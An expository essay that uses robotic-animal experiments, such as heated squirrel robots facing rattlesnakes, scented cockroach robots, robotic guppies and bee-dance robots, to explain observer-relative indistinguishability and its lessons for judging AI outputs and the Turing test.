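# Observer-relative indistinguishability: what robotic-animal experiments show about AI evaluation

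## What does it mean for a copy to be indistinguishable, and to whom?

For decades, ethologists, biologists who study animal behaviour, have put artificial animals in front of live ones to find out what the live ones respond to. The artificial animal, or replica, can be a robot, a stuffed skin, a painted dummy or a 3D-printed model. The replica has gained acceptance if a live animal behaves towards it as it would towards another live animal, on whatever behaviour the researcher has chosen to measure. People test artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. A system produces an essay, a program or a proof, and a person, another AI model or a piece of software judges it. In both fields a copy can pass with one judge and fail with another, and ethologists have had much longer to work out why.

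*Study of Squirrel–Rattlesnake Interaction in Laboratory and Natural Settings* (Joshi, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot made from a stuffed California ground squirrel, with a motor to wag the tail and separate heaters for the tail and body. Live squirrels warm their tails when they confront rattlesnakes, which can sense infrared. The robot looks the same to the eye whether the tail heater is on or off, but the fourteen rattlesnakes in the laboratory trials coiled and rattled only when the wagging tail was warm. Gopher snakes hunt the same squirrels but cannot sense infrared, and squirrels wag cool tails at them. A cool tail should therefore not make a gopher snake suspicious, though this contrast comes from observing live squirrels, not from trials with the robot. Live squirrels tended to startle at the robot in early tests, possibly because they could hear its motor.

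Indistinguishability is a relation between a copy, a reference and an observer, so it makes little sense to call the cool-tailed robot a good or bad copy without saying who is observing it. The reference is whatever the copy has to match, in this case a live squirrel facing a snake. An observer is anything whose response can differ between the two, such as an animal, a person, an AI model or a program. (Ethologists call an animal in this position a receiver.) A copy is indistinguishable from the reference to a given observer when nothing that reaches the observer would let it tell the two apart better than by guessing. The copy can still have discrepancies, which are any differences from the reference, noticed or not. The robot's cool tail is a discrepancy even if no observer present can sense its temperature.

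*Feeling the heat* (Blumstein, 2007), a commentary on the first squirrel-robot results, traces this idea to Jakob von Uexküll, who held in the 1930s that nobody can understand an animal's behaviour without understanding its *Umwelt*, the perceptual world peculiar to its species. Blumstein calls heat a "private infrared channel" between squirrel and rattlesnake, which a researcher watching by eye could have missed for years.

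### What one needs to know about an observer

A channel here is the part of the world an observer has access to, such as visible light, infrared or the text of an answer. Within a channel, the observer may respond to one cue, a single feature such as scent or eye shape, or to many together. Its decision rule is how it gets from what it receives to what it does, and two observers with the same senses can have different rules. Da Cunha, Mead and Horne (2026), in *The multimodal display of rattlesnakes is a deterring signal*, showed one robotic rattlesnake to 38 species of zoo animal and saw stronger fear in species whose natural range overlaps with rattlesnakes'. They suggest that this fear is evolved and innate, which would mean the species differ in their decision rules more than in their hearing or eyesight.

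Whether a copy is indistinguishable also depends on how much time the observer has and what it may do in that time. An animal that can only watch a replica for ten seconds is less able to tell it from the real thing than one that can approach it, nudge it and wait for a response. The two possible errors, accepting a copy and rejecting the real thing, also rarely do equal harm. Specifying the channel, the rule, the time and the harm from each error is enough to turn a vague question about realism into one with a numerical answer.

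### The best an observer can do

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and presents either the copy or the reference depending on how it lands. The observer has to say which. Write P for the probability distribution of what reaches the observer from the copy, and Q for the distribution of what reaches it from the reference. Both are distributions because live squirrels vary and senses are noisy. Any decision rule, however elaborate, comes down to a set of possible receptions, call it E, on which the observer answers "copy". The observer is right about copies with probability P(E) and right about references with probability 1 − Q(E), so

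accuracy = ½ P(E) + ½ [1 − Q(E)] = ½ + ½ [P(E) − Q(E)].

The best choice of E contains every reception that is likelier to come from the copy than from the reference. For that set, the gap P(E) − Q(E) is the total variation distance between the distributions:

TV(P, Q) = max over E of [P(E) − Q(E)] = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + TV/2. TV is the observer's distinguishing advantage, which measures how far its accuracy can exceed guessing on a scale from 0, when the distributions coincide, to 1, when they never overlap. Suppose a robot squirrel's motor whirs audibly in 30 out of 100 presentations, live squirrels never whir, and everything else matches. Then TV is 0.3. A listener who answers "copy" at every whir and "reference" otherwise is right 65% of the time, which is the best any rule can do, while a deaf observer is right only 50% of the time.

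A fair coin should decide whether the observer sees a genuine item or a copy. If 95 of every 100 items were genuine, an observer that approved everything would be right 95% of the time, even if it couldn't tell genuine items from copies.

An observer who receives only part of what another observer receives, or a blurred version of it, cannot have the larger advantage. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds because the better-informed observer could always discard or blur the extra signal, apply the other observer's rule, and do just as well.

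The inequality ranks two observers only when one receives everything the other does. It can't rank a rattlesnake and a person, because the snake senses infrared but, as Joshi and colleagues note, is less sensitive to fine visual detail and airborne sound. A badly stitched squirrel with a warm tail might fool the snake but not the person, and a well-made one with a cold tail might do the reverse. The inequality also concerns the best rule available on each channel, and an observer with the wider channel may not use the extra information it receives.

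*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) applies the same mathematics to machine-written text. It scores a text generator as twice the lowest error rate any classifier could reach in telling its output from human text, using a given set of features. This equals 1 − TV, so a score of 1 means the two are indistinguishable by those features and 0 means the classifier never errs. One test used news headlines from a neural network, primitive by current standards, that was set to pick its more probable words more often. When the classifier had only the average of twenty crowdworkers' ratings of how typical each headline seemed, the score was 0.92, or about 54% accuracy, which is close to guessing. Adding the probability the network had assigned to each headline, adjusted for length, lowered the score to 0.26, or 87% accuracy.

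The headlines were the same, and only the channel had changed. Because of that setting, the network produced a narrow range of headlines to which it assigned high probability, while human editors also wrote many that it would hardly ever produce. Nobody can detect this difference by reading one headline and judging whether it sounds normal. Hashimoto and colleagues also give the extreme case of a model that returns the same good sentence every time, which looks perfect to a judge who sees one sentence at a time and has no access to the model. They rightly conclude that a limited set of features can show that a model is poor but "cannot certify that it is good".

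The same asymmetry applies to animals. An animal can respond only to differences it senses, so if rattlesnakes behave differently towards warm and cool tails, they must have sensed the difference. If they had behaved the same way towards both, they might still have sensed it without showing it in the behaviour that the researchers recorded.

### Sensitivity, criterion and repeated looks

Total variation covers any signal at all, but it is hard to estimate from a few dozen responses. Psychologists often use a simpler model, signal detection theory. It treats the observer's evidence on each look as a single noisy number that follows one bell curve for references and another, shifted sideways, for copies. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The criterion is the point on the scale beyond which the observer responds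 "copy". If H is the share of copies the observer calls copies, and F the share of references it wrongly calls copies, then for bell curves of equal width

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations. With the criterion midway between the peaks, accuracy on single items is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of z.

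Three hypothetical observers compare a live squirrel with a replica that matches it in everything except heat. One cannot sense heat, one senses the difference faintly (d′ = 0.2), and one senses it well (d′ = 2).

| Observer | One item, one look | Copy and reference side by side | One item, 100 independent looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to heat (d′ = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Faint heat sense (d′ = 0.2) | 54% | 56% | 84% |
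| Good heat sense (d′ = 2) | 84% | 92% | almost 100% |

An observer who sees the copy or the original alone identifies it correctly with probability Φ(1), or 84%. An observer who sees them side by side can subtract one piece of evidence from the other. The gap between the means is still 2, but the noise in the difference is √2, so accuracy rises to Φ(2/√2), or 92%. With the faint sense, accuracy from a single look is 54%, which an experimenter could easily mistake for chance. Averaging 100 independent looks cuts the noise by a factor of ten without changing the gap, so d′ rises from 0.2 to 2 and accuracy to 84%. Averaging doesn't help the heat-blind observer, because it has no heat evidence to average.

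Whether observations are independent depends on where the noise comes from. If it arises afresh in the observer's senses at each glance, a hundred glances at one robot count as a hundred independent observations. If it comes from natural variation among squirrels, looking repeatedly at one individual doesn't remove it. The observer then needs many squirrels and many robots, in batches known to be all of one kind.

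A dispute over detecting AI-written text depended on this difference between one sample and many. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved that no detector can have an area under the ROC curve above ½ + TV − TV²/2. This area is the detector's side-by-side accuracy, the chance that it ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. At a TV of 0.1 the ceiling is about 0.6, and they concluded that reliable detection is impossible when TV is small.

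Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula but disputed the conclusion. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can usually read many of its posts. If the posts are independent and come from a single source, the total variation between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, provided the two distributions differ at all. If the distance for a single text is δ, on the order of 1/δ² texts are enough, so halving δ roughly quadruples the number needed. This guarantee applies to an ideal detector that knows both distributions exactly, which no real detector does. Both sides' mathematics was sound, but one assumed an observer with a single text and the other an observer with many.

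Extra looks raise sensitivity, while the consequences of errors move the criterion. A small bird that ignores a real hawk may die, while one that flees a wooden hawk loses a few seconds of feeding. Suppose the bird has a d′ of 2, so it could sort real hawks from wooden ones with 84% accuracy if it had reason to, and ignoring a real hawk is nine times as harmful as fleeing a wooden one. If real and wooden hawks are equally likely, the rule that minimizes expected harm has the bird flee from 54% of wooden hawks. If the harms are reversed, it flees from only 2%, although its ability to tell the hawks apart is the same. A researcher who knows only how often an animal accepted a replica therefore cannot say whether the animal failed to detect the difference or had little to gain by acting on it. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher also needs the animal's responses to the reference.

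### Turing's interrogator and other judges

The most famous test of indistinguishability specified its observer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with a party game in which an interrogator questions an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before, so the baseline was the error rate in the original game. Players type their answers, and the interrogator may not see, touch or hear them. Turing restricted the channel this way because he saw no point in penalising a machine for its appearance.

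Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He did not call this a pass mark, although later writers have often used it as one. On the scale above, 70% accuracy is an advantage of 0.4. It is a side-by-side figure, since the interrogator questions both players. In the bell-curve model it corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74, and the same interrogator, facing one player at a time, would be right only about 64% of the time, so a change of format alone can improve a machine's score.

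The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025) concludes in *Types and Degrees of Turing Indistinguishability; Thinking and Consciousness* that there is no single Turing test. He describes a low bar, where ordinary users talk with a machine for about five minutes and it passes if 20% of them guess wrong (an advantage of 0.6). At his high bar, experts talk with it for an hour or more, and it fails if even 55% guess right (an advantage of 0.1). The result also depends on the topic and the judge's tools. A machine might pass on sport and fashion but fail on consciousness, and a judge with detection software is a different observer from one without it. Which bar to choose depends on the purpose. A customer service bot needs to get through a short exchange on a few topics, whereas people may expect hours of conversation from an artificial companion.

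Checking the high bar also takes a lot of data. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it takes nearly 800 independent verdicts to distinguish judges who are right 55% of the time from judges who are guessing. Joshi and colleagues had fourteen snakes. A small experiment that finds no difference between copy and reference may well have missed a modest ability to tell them apart.

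Two decades earlier, *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2001) arranged such tests in a hierarchy. The lowest level, t1, covers toy models that reproduce a fragment of what a person can do. T2 is the pen-pal test, conducted entirely in words. T3 adds everything a body can do in the world, T4 adds the inner workings, and T5 adds every measurable property. From T2 upward, each level includes the observations available at the level below and adds more, so by the data-processing inequality a discrepancy detectable at one level remains detectable at the next. Harnad adds that each species could in principle have its own hierarchy, with toy models of molluscs and mice as well as people.

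Harnad would nonetheless resist part of this framing. He thinks the test is meant to build something that really has the capacity and can sustain it for a lifetime, and that fooling 70% of people once is scientifically meaningless. That objection is strong if the aim is to explain or detect a mind. Harnad holds that T3 is the right level for that purpose, while Schwitzgebel doubts that any level of outward resemblance would settle whether a machine is conscious. An ethologist with a robotic squirrel has a more limited aim. The robot plainly isn't a squirrel, and a result that holds for one kind of snake over a few minutes is useful as long as nobody extends it to other observers or longer encounters.

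### When the reference is a good answer

One of Turing's specimen questions asks the player to add 34957 to 70764. After about thirty seconds, the player replies 105621. The reply is wrong by 100, but it is a rather good imitation of a person doing sums.

Many AI evaluators care only whether a proof is valid, a program works or medical advice is safe, not whether the output resembles human work. The reference is then any correct or acceptable output, and there may be thousands of these with almost no text in common. The same mathematics applies if P describes what the judge receives from faulty outputs and Q what it receives from acceptable ones. A judge with no advantage approves both equally often. Someone still has to choose what counts as acceptable. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that some tasks need only some good output, while others, such as dialogue, need the whole range of good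 outputs. A model that produces only one excellent sentence passes by the first standard and fails by the second. They also point out that the standard can come from experts instead of ordinary writers.

Four kinds of observer matter in these evaluations. A human rater is a person who scores or compares outputs, often quickly and without seeing how the system produced them. A model judge is an AI model that does the same job. An automated grader is a fixed program such as a test suite, an answer key or a proof checker. A test suite that never runs the faulty line cannot distinguish a broken program from a sound one, however often it runs, just as a gopher snake cannot distinguish a warm tail from a cool one. A downstream system is whatever uses the output, such as the code base that takes in a patch or the next model that trains on the text. It may never issue a verdict, but it can work or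 break depending on which output it gets.

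## Which senses does a robotic animal have to satisfy?

An ethologist who builds a replica usually doesn't know at the start which of the receiver's senses it has to satisfy. The standard way to find out is to change one cue, keep everything else the same and see whether the animal's behaviour changes. Niko Tinbergen did this in the 1940s with wooden gull heads. Herring gull chicks peck at a red patch on a parent's yellow beak, and *Active interactions between animals and technology* (Papadopoulou, Ball et al., 2025) recounts that they pecked at a red spot on an artificial beak in the same way.

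Experimenters can alter a live animal instead of using a robot, but Frohnwieser, Murray and colleagues (2016) point out in *Using Robots to Understand Animal Cognition* that changing its colour or masking its smell may also change how it behaves. Experimenters then can't tell which change the test animal responded to. Video avoids that problem, but a film that looks right to people may look wrong to the test animal. Screens mix colours for the three types of colour receptor in the human eye, leave out ultraviolet and infrared, and change frames at a rate that some animals may see as a series of still images.

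Changing one cue can accidentally change another. Male swordtails, a kind of small fish, have a long tail extension called a sword, and females might like it only because it makes a male look bigger. Krause, Winfield and Deneubourg, in *Interactive Robots in Experimental Biology*, describe an experiment that tested this with animated males. Removing the sword made the fish smaller, so the experimenters enlarged its body to make up for the lost area. They found that the sword did more than make the male look bigger.

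The result then needs two fixed points. The response to a live animal shows what a perfect copy would get, and the response to a control object, such as the same robot without its scent, shows what almost any object in that place would get. A simple score places the replica between them:

acceptance = (response to replica − response to control) / (response to live animal − response to control).

A score of 0 means the replica did no better than the control, and a score of 1 means it did as well as a live animal. The same replica can score differently on different behaviours.

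### Cockroaches and a scented box

In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) built a robot that no person would mistake for a cockroach. It was a box on wheels, 41 mm by 30 mm, with about twice the footprint of the American cockroaches it was meant to join. The team roughly matched the cockroaches' size and speed but did not try to copy their shape.

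The team took much more care over the smell. Cockroaches recognise each other mainly by touching and smelling a blend of hydrocarbons on the body surface. The team used a solvent to extract this blend from adult males, then wrapped each robot, apart from its sensors, in filter paper carrying the same amount per square centimetre as a live cockroach.

Each trial took place in a round arena a metre across, with two plastic discs hanging three centimetres above the floor as shelters. Cockroaches prefer to rest in the dark and in company, so they tend to gather under one disc. The researchers ran 30 trials with 16 cockroaches and 30 with 12 cockroaches and 4 robots, and checked where they were after three hours. With two equally dark shelters, the mixed groups settled on one of them in 28 trials, and on average 75% of the cockroaches and 85% of the robots ended up under it. The groups without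 robots settled on one shelter in 20 trials.

The researchers then made one shelter slightly lighter than the other (100 lux against 75). Without robots, the cockroaches made a clear choice in 22 of 30 trials, and in 27% of those they chose the lighter shelter. When the researchers added robots programmed to favour the lighter shelter, the mixed group chose it in 61% of the trials that ended in a choice. In the other 39%, the robots finished under the darker shelter with the cockroaches, because their program also made them stay longer where they had company.

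Four robots could sway twelve insects because a cockroach's urge to leave a shelter drops steeply as the shelter fills. Under the lighter disc, a cockroach on its own left after about 15 seconds on average, while one in a group of six stayed for more than five minutes. The team's model puts this as

leaving rate = θ / [1 + ρ((x + βr)/S)²],

where x is the number of cockroaches under the shelter, r the number of robots and S the number of cockroaches it can hold. The constant θ is higher for the lighter shelter, and ρ sets how strongly company matters. Because the number of companions is squared, a small early lead tends to grow. The constant β is how many cockroaches one robot counts for. At 0 the insects would ignore it, and at 1 they would treat it as one of their own. Halloy and colleagues set β to 1, and their simulated groups chose the lighter shelter 60% of the time, very close to the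 61% they observed.

In their supplement, the team also compared scented robots with robots wrapped in paper treated only with solvent. They first placed one motionless robot of each kind under separate shelters in an arena with ten cockroaches. In more than two thirds of the 24 trials, at least 80% of the cockroaches ended up with the scented robot. The team then let a single robot drive around among ten cockroaches and timed each encounter in the open. The table compares those times with the average stay under a lighter shelter, calculated from the measured leaving rates.

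| Companion | Average contact in the open | Average stay under a lighter shelter |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.2 s |
| Unscented robot | 2.5 s | – |
| Scented robot | 7.5 s | 17.5 s |
| Another cockroach | 9.5 s | 24.4 s |

No contact with the unscented robot lasted longer than ten seconds. The robot also stopped the cockroaches from clustering, so a moving robot without the scent seems to have been worse than no robot.

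The scented robot's acceptance score for contact time is about 0.7. The difference from a live cockroach was not statistically significant, but with only 24 contacts of very uneven length, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The score for time spent under the shelter, with an empty shelter as the control, is only about a quarter. The leaving rate with a robot is closer to the rate for a cockroach alone than to the rate with a live companion, although Halloy and colleagues describe the robot and live-companion rates as close. The model's good fit suggests that this shortfall had little effect on how whole groups behaved. The scent tests show that scent governs encounters and gathering, but they involved at most two robots at a time, so they don't show how much of the rise from 27% to 61% depended on scent.

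### Guppies, eyes and swimming style

Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues (2016), in *RoboFish*, towed a 3 cm printed guppy around a tank with a magnet under the floor. The replica had no beating tail and rode on a clear plastic stick above a whitish plate, which a person would notice at once. To find out whether its eyes mattered, the researchers tested six female guppies with two replicas that were identical except that one had flat painted eyes and the other had glass eyes 3 mm across. Both replicas moved in open loop, following a preset path without reacting to the live fish.

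The experiment measured the share of time a guppy spent within 20 cm of the replica, using 24 pairs of live guppies for comparison. Guppies spent significantly less time near the painted-eyed replica than near the glass-eyed one or a live fish. They spent about as much time near the glass-eyed replica as live guppies spent near each other. Six fish are enough to reveal a large effect of the eyes, but too few to establish that the glass-eyed replica was as good as a live companion. The measure is also coarse, because a circle of that radius covers about a sixth of the tank, so a fish could spend some time near the replica just by swimming around.

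A second experiment varied the swimming style. Live guppies swim in bursts. The team filmed sixteen females, which typically paused for 0.8 seconds, sped up to nearly 6 cm per second within half a second, sometimes cruised, and then slowed to another stop. Six guppies met a glass-eyed replica that copied this pattern, and six others met one that moved at a constant 6 cm per second. The first group spent significantly more time close to the replica (P = 0.013).

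This result may overstate how much guppies care about swimming style. A replica that never stops also has a higher average speed than one that keeps pausing, so some fish may simply have fallen behind. A steady replica slowed to the same average speed would have separated the two explanations.

In a related test, Bierbach, Lukas and colleagues (*Insights into the Social Behavior of Surface and Cave-Dwelling Fish*, 2018) used similar equipment with mollies, close relatives of guppies. Mollies from surface streams followed the replica in the light. In darkness they stayed near a live fish but were not attracted to the replica. The result is tentative because there were only three fish in each condition, but it is consistent with the replica supplying the visual cues and lacking whatever mollies use in the dark.

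### Honeybee robots in a dark hive

A honeybee that has found food can tell other bees where it is by dancing on the vertical comb. She walks a short straight line while wagging her body and buzzing her wings, then circles back to the start and repeats this. She usually alternates between circling left and right, so her path makes a figure of eight. The angle between the straight run and vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and a longer run means the food is farther away. Other bees follow her closely in complete darkness.

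For decades, researchers failed to direct bees anywhere with a model dancer. They tried a waggling microphone coated in wax, a polystyrene model, and real bees that had been paralysed, which they moved and vibrated. The hive bees showed great interest in each but did not go out to look for food. Michelsen, Andersen and colleagues (1992), in *How honeybees perceive communication dances, studied by means of a mechanical model*, succeeded with a piece of brass covered in beeswax, with a bit of razor blade for wings. Unlike the earlier models, it stirred the surrounding air much as a live dancer's wings do. Its looks were unimportant because the hive is dark, as Patricelli (2010) remarks in *Robotics in the Study of Animal Behavior*.

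Smell did matter, because the bees were liable to attack the model unless the team first left it in the hive for twelve hours so that its wax took on the colony's odour. The team then placed eight scented baits in a ring 370 metres from the hive and counted the bees that came to each. About 80% came to the bait the model had indicated, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. The baits' scent can't explain this, since all eight had it. When the team changed the target by 90 degrees the next day, with the wind unchanged, the bees changed direction too.

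A computer controlled each part of the dance separately, so the team could make the parts indicate different directions. In one version the model wagged on the way back, so the wagging run pointed one way and the figure of eight pointed the other. About half the bees went where the wagging run pointed, and fewer than one in ten went where the figure of eight did. The bees seem to use the figure of eight, the dance's familiar shape in diagrams, mainly to predict where the next wagging run will start. When the team moved both wagging runs in each cycle, followers kept arriving too late, and the dance recruited no bees.

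Michelsen and colleagues estimate that a live dancer recruits five to ten times as many bees as even the best version of the model, and their experiments had to run for at least three hours to collect a few dozen recruits. Many recruits also searched close to the hive when the model had indicated 1,500 metres. The pitch of the buzz is one possible cause. The model's wing always vibrated at 280 Hz, while another researcher had just found that live dancers buzz at about 315 Hz for food 50 metres away and 207 Hz for food 1,600 metres away. If bees use pitch as well as duration to judge distance, the model's dance indicated two different distances.

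Michelsen and colleagues tried to improve their model bee by warming it. Live dancers are hotter than other bees, with a surface temperature above 40 °C, so heating should have made the model a better copy. But the bees attacked it heavily every time it went above 34 °C. The team doesn't explain why. The bees may accept heat only in combination with something the model lacked, or the warm wax may have given off a smell they disliked.

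*Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers* (Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a later robot, made from sponge and plastic foil and kept among hive odours for several days before the experiments. Over 13 days, there were 80 cases in which a bee followed the robot for at least three wagging runs in a row. All of them occurred on 8 of those days, and on the other days the robot attracted no followers. These bees followed for 7.2 runs on average, compared with 5.5 for followers of live dancers. The difference may not mean that bees accepted the robot more fully than a live dancer, because followers of a live dancer usually have to jostle for position, while the robot almost always had just one follower.

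Landgraf and colleagues tracked four bees by radar, but did not compare how many bees the robot recruited with how many a live dancer recruits. One bee, which had only ever fed at one site, followed 31 of the robot's runs pointing to another site and flew there first, then turned back to the site it knew. A second followed 47 runs, set off roughly in the indicated direction and then drifted to a familiar feeder 30 degrees away. A third flew where the robot pointed, but only after the bee had begun to follow the dance in earnest. The fourth hardly followed the robot at all and went back to a place it already knew. The researchers call these numbers anecdotal. They suspect that the robot's materials gave off an unpleasant odour and that it lacked a dancer's warmth, and they planned to build the next robot into the comb so that it would smell like the rest of the hive.

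### Cues that work only together

Changing one cue at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of cues. Patricelli describes experiments by Peter Narins and colleagues with a robotic dart-poison frog, whose throat inflated while a loudspeaker played a call. Territorial males became aggressive only when the call and the moving throat were presented together. An experimenter who tested the throat in silence would have concluded that it didn't matter. With five cues that are either present or absent, changing one at a time takes six replicas, while testing every combination takes 2⁵, or 32. Few laboratories can test that many when each test takes an afternoon or an animal that can't be reused.

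Female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls, but they also respond to a male's inflating throat. Taylor and colleagues, whose work Patricelli summarises, let females choose between a call from a bare loudspeaker, which served as the control, and the same call paired with a visual cue. The cue was a robot frog with a moving throat, the moving throat alone, a motionless model or a video. In their review, Frohnwieser and colleagues conclude that the inflation of the throat matters more than having a realistic frog around it.

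Movement can matter even when the skin is real. Australian brush-turkeys hatch from eggs buried in mounds of rotting vegetation and get no parental care, but the chicks still find others of their own age and form groups. Göth and Evans (2004), in *Social responses without early experience*, investigated what the chicks look for. According to Science News' *To study turkey instincts, consider robot turkeys*, Göth and Evans made robots from toy-car motors and the skins of chicks that had died naturally. They put two-day-old chicks that had never seen another brush-turkey into a T-shaped arena, with a pecking robot in one arm and, in the other, a robot that either stood still or only turned its head from side to side. They also used filters to change the robots' colours.

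Frohnwieser and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that both movement and colour affect how animals treat a robot. Göth and Evans conclude that the chicks need little or no experience to respond to fairly specific cues, and suggest that the chicks' predators may be poor at sensing these cues.

### When a mismatch costs nothing

The animals' responses show that human judgments of resemblance are a poor guide to whether animals will accept a robot. To a person, the wheeled box looks much less like a cockroach than the painted-eyed replica looks like a guppy. But even a large mismatch adds nothing to the receiver's distinguishing advantage if it is in a channel the receiver doesn't use. A difference that a person would struggle to find can end acceptance if the receiver does use that channel. For example, the scented and unscented cockroach robots looked the same, and the two guppy replicas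 differed only in their eyes.

A receiver can use different channels in different situations. A brass model works well enough as a bee in a dark hive, but nobody has shown that it would on a flower. Adding a realistic feature does not always help either, and heating the robotic bee did not.

The evidence that some mismatches are harmless is also weaker than the evidence that others greatly reduce a replica's effect. Halloy and colleagues tested robots with and without scent, so the effect of scent is clear. But they gave every robot the same box-shaped body, and Michelsen's team did not test their brass bee against one with a more lifelike body. Both replicas worked despite their shapes, but they might have worked better with more lifelike ones. Cockroaches stayed only a little longer under a shelter with a scented robot than under an empty one, and the brass bee drew a fifth to a tenth as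 many recruits as a live dancer. Some of that shortfall could come from features that the researchers assumed the animals ignored.

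## Why does the same replica work on one receiver and fail on another?

Changing one cue at a time shows which cues matter to one kind of receiver. To find out whether they matter to another, a researcher has to show the same replica to a different kind of receiver. If the two behave differently, one may sense something the other can't. They may also sense the same thing but have learned or inherited different responses to it. Or they may agree about what the replica probably is, while one has much more to lose by being wrong. All of these can produce the same difference in behaviour, so it usually takes a further comparison to tell them apart.

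### A warm tail and two kinds of snake

Aaron Rundus and colleagues, who published the first results in 2007, did not test their robotic ground squirrel on gopher snakes, so it is not as simple a case of receivers with different senses as it looks. To compare gopher snakes with rattlesnakes, they filmed 12 live adult squirrels with infrared cameras, as Sohn recounts in *Hot tail gives warning*. The squirrels were about equally active with both snakes and wagged their tails about as often, according to the University of Maryland's *Ground squirrels use an infrared signal to deter rattlesnake predation*, so exertion doesn't explain the extra heat in front of rattlesnakes. Filming squirrels could not establish how either snake responds to a warm or a cool tail.

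Joshi and colleagues needed a squirrel that would wag its tail at a rattlesnake without warming the tail. Live squirrels don't do this, so they used a robot. For 14 weeks, the rattlesnakes ate dead rat pups inside an artificial burrow, which gave them a reason to go in. In the trials, a snake found the burrow unguarded, guarded by the robot wagging a cool tail, or guarded by the robot wagging a warm one. The team had stored the robot with used squirrel bedding so that it smelled like a squirrel, and a computer made it wag more as the snake came closer.

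The cool-tailed robot still had some effect on the snakes, which moved and stretched out less when facing it than when no squirrel was in the way. The warm tail had a much stronger effect. Snakes that met it spent more time facing the robot and more time cocked to strike. They also took longest to enter the burrow when the tail was warm, although the difference from the cool tail was only a tendency.

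Heat, then, adds to the effect of a wagging tail on a snake that can sense heat. The trials did not include a warm tail that stayed still, so they don't show whether heat alone would have an effect. Blumstein reports the team's guess that heat makes the squirrel seem bigger and therefore more of a threat to the snake.

A full test would show both tails to gopher snakes as well. Temperature should make no difference to them, but the trials would also test whether a cool wagging tail is enough to make a gopher snake behave defensively. Squirrels may wag cool tails at gopher snakes because it works, or because they have no better option.

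### A robotic fish in the dark

Bierbach and colleagues tested the same robotic fish with two populations of one species: surface mollies, which live in streams in southern Mexico, and cave mollies, which descend from surface fish that moved into a dark cave. Cave mollies have almost no pigment and smaller but working eyes, and they seem to rely more on chemical cues and on sensing movements in the water. The researchers expected them to be less sociable than surface mollies in the light but better at staying close to companions in the dark.

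Each fish spent three minutes with a live companion or with the replica, a printed molly 35 mm long that followed a fixed zigzag path. In the dark trials, infrared lamps lit the tank for the camera with light the fish could not see. The researchers compared the real distances between the fish and its companion with distances calculated after shuffling the fish's positions in time. Shuffling preserves any preference the fish has for one part of the tank but removes any sign of following, so it is a better control than counting how often the two were close.

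Both cave and surface mollies followed the replica in the light about as closely as they followed a live fish, and neither followed it in the dark. Unlike surface mollies, cave mollies also ignored live companions in the dark, so no acceptance score can be calculated for them in that condition, and even a perfect robot would have failed.

The cave mollies' indifference may depend more on how much they gain from company than on what they can sense. No fish-eating fish or birds live in their cave, and the water bugs, spiders and crabs that hunt them mostly wait at the edges of the pools. Swimming close together may give them little protection there, whereas surface fish may need that protection even at night. This is the researchers' guess, and the evidence for it is thin. With only three fish in each condition, chance alone would completely separate the surface mollies from the cave mollies,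 in one direction or the other, one time in ten. The researchers had also raised the cave mollies under ordinary day and night lighting, with only a week of darkness before the test.

### A frog's throat, seen and heard

Female túngara frogs and fringe-lipped bats both respond to a male túngara frog's call and his inflating throat. The bats use the call to find and eat him. In one set of trials with robotic frogs, all ten wild-caught bats first attacked a robot with a moving throat rather than one that played the call with its throat still.

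A female frog sees the throat move, but a bat detects the movement by echolocation. Bats still preferred the moving throat in the dark. They lost the preference when experimenters covered the throats with clear spheres, which let light through but blocked the echoes. The experimenters also bounced artificial bat calls off the robot and found that its echo was much like that of an inflated dead frog. They could not have learned this by looking at the robot. A video of an inflating throat might work on a female frog, but an echolocating bat would detect only the flat surface of the screen.

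Receivers that detect the same movement can still give it different weight. In *Multimodal weighting differences by bats and their prey* (2017), Gomes, Halfwerk and colleagues let bats choose between robotic frogs with louder and quieter calls. The bats attacked the louder one more often, but adding a moving throat to the quieter one made them more likely to attack it. Earlier studies had found that a moving throat does not make a quiet call more attractive to female frogs. A quiet male that inflates his throat may therefore attract more bats without attracting more mates.

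The weakness in this argument is that the females and the bats took part in separate experiments, so a difference in loudness or layout could account for some of the disagreement. *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness* (2025) controlled the signals more carefully, playing bats and female frogs frog signals from the same source through equipment calibrated in the same way. The receivers still differed, though. The five bats first had to learn to hunt at small feeding platforms above the loudspeakers. Bats are also looking for a meal and females for a mate, so there's no reason to expect the same mistake to be equally harmful to both.

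### A rattle in front of 38 species

Receivers can also respond differently to a replica even when they all see and hear it reasonably well. Da Cunha and colleagues made a robotic rattlesnake by scanning a preserved western diamondback in its coiled, defensive posture and printing a copy. They fitted it with a real rattle and a small motor to shake it. Of the 38 species they tested at the El Paso Zoo, 16 have natural ranges that overlap with those of rattlesnakes.

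Each animal had three trials in its own enclosure. The first had only food, the second added the robot sitting silently about half a metre from the food, and in the third the robot rattled when the animal came within a metre of it or the food. Two people who had not been at the zoo scored the videos on a four-step scale of no reaction, apprehension, startle and fleeing. Animals reacted more strongly to the silent robot than to food alone, and most strongly when it rattled. Species that share rattlesnakes' range showed significantly more fear than other species when the robot rattled, but not when it sat silent (p = 0.09).

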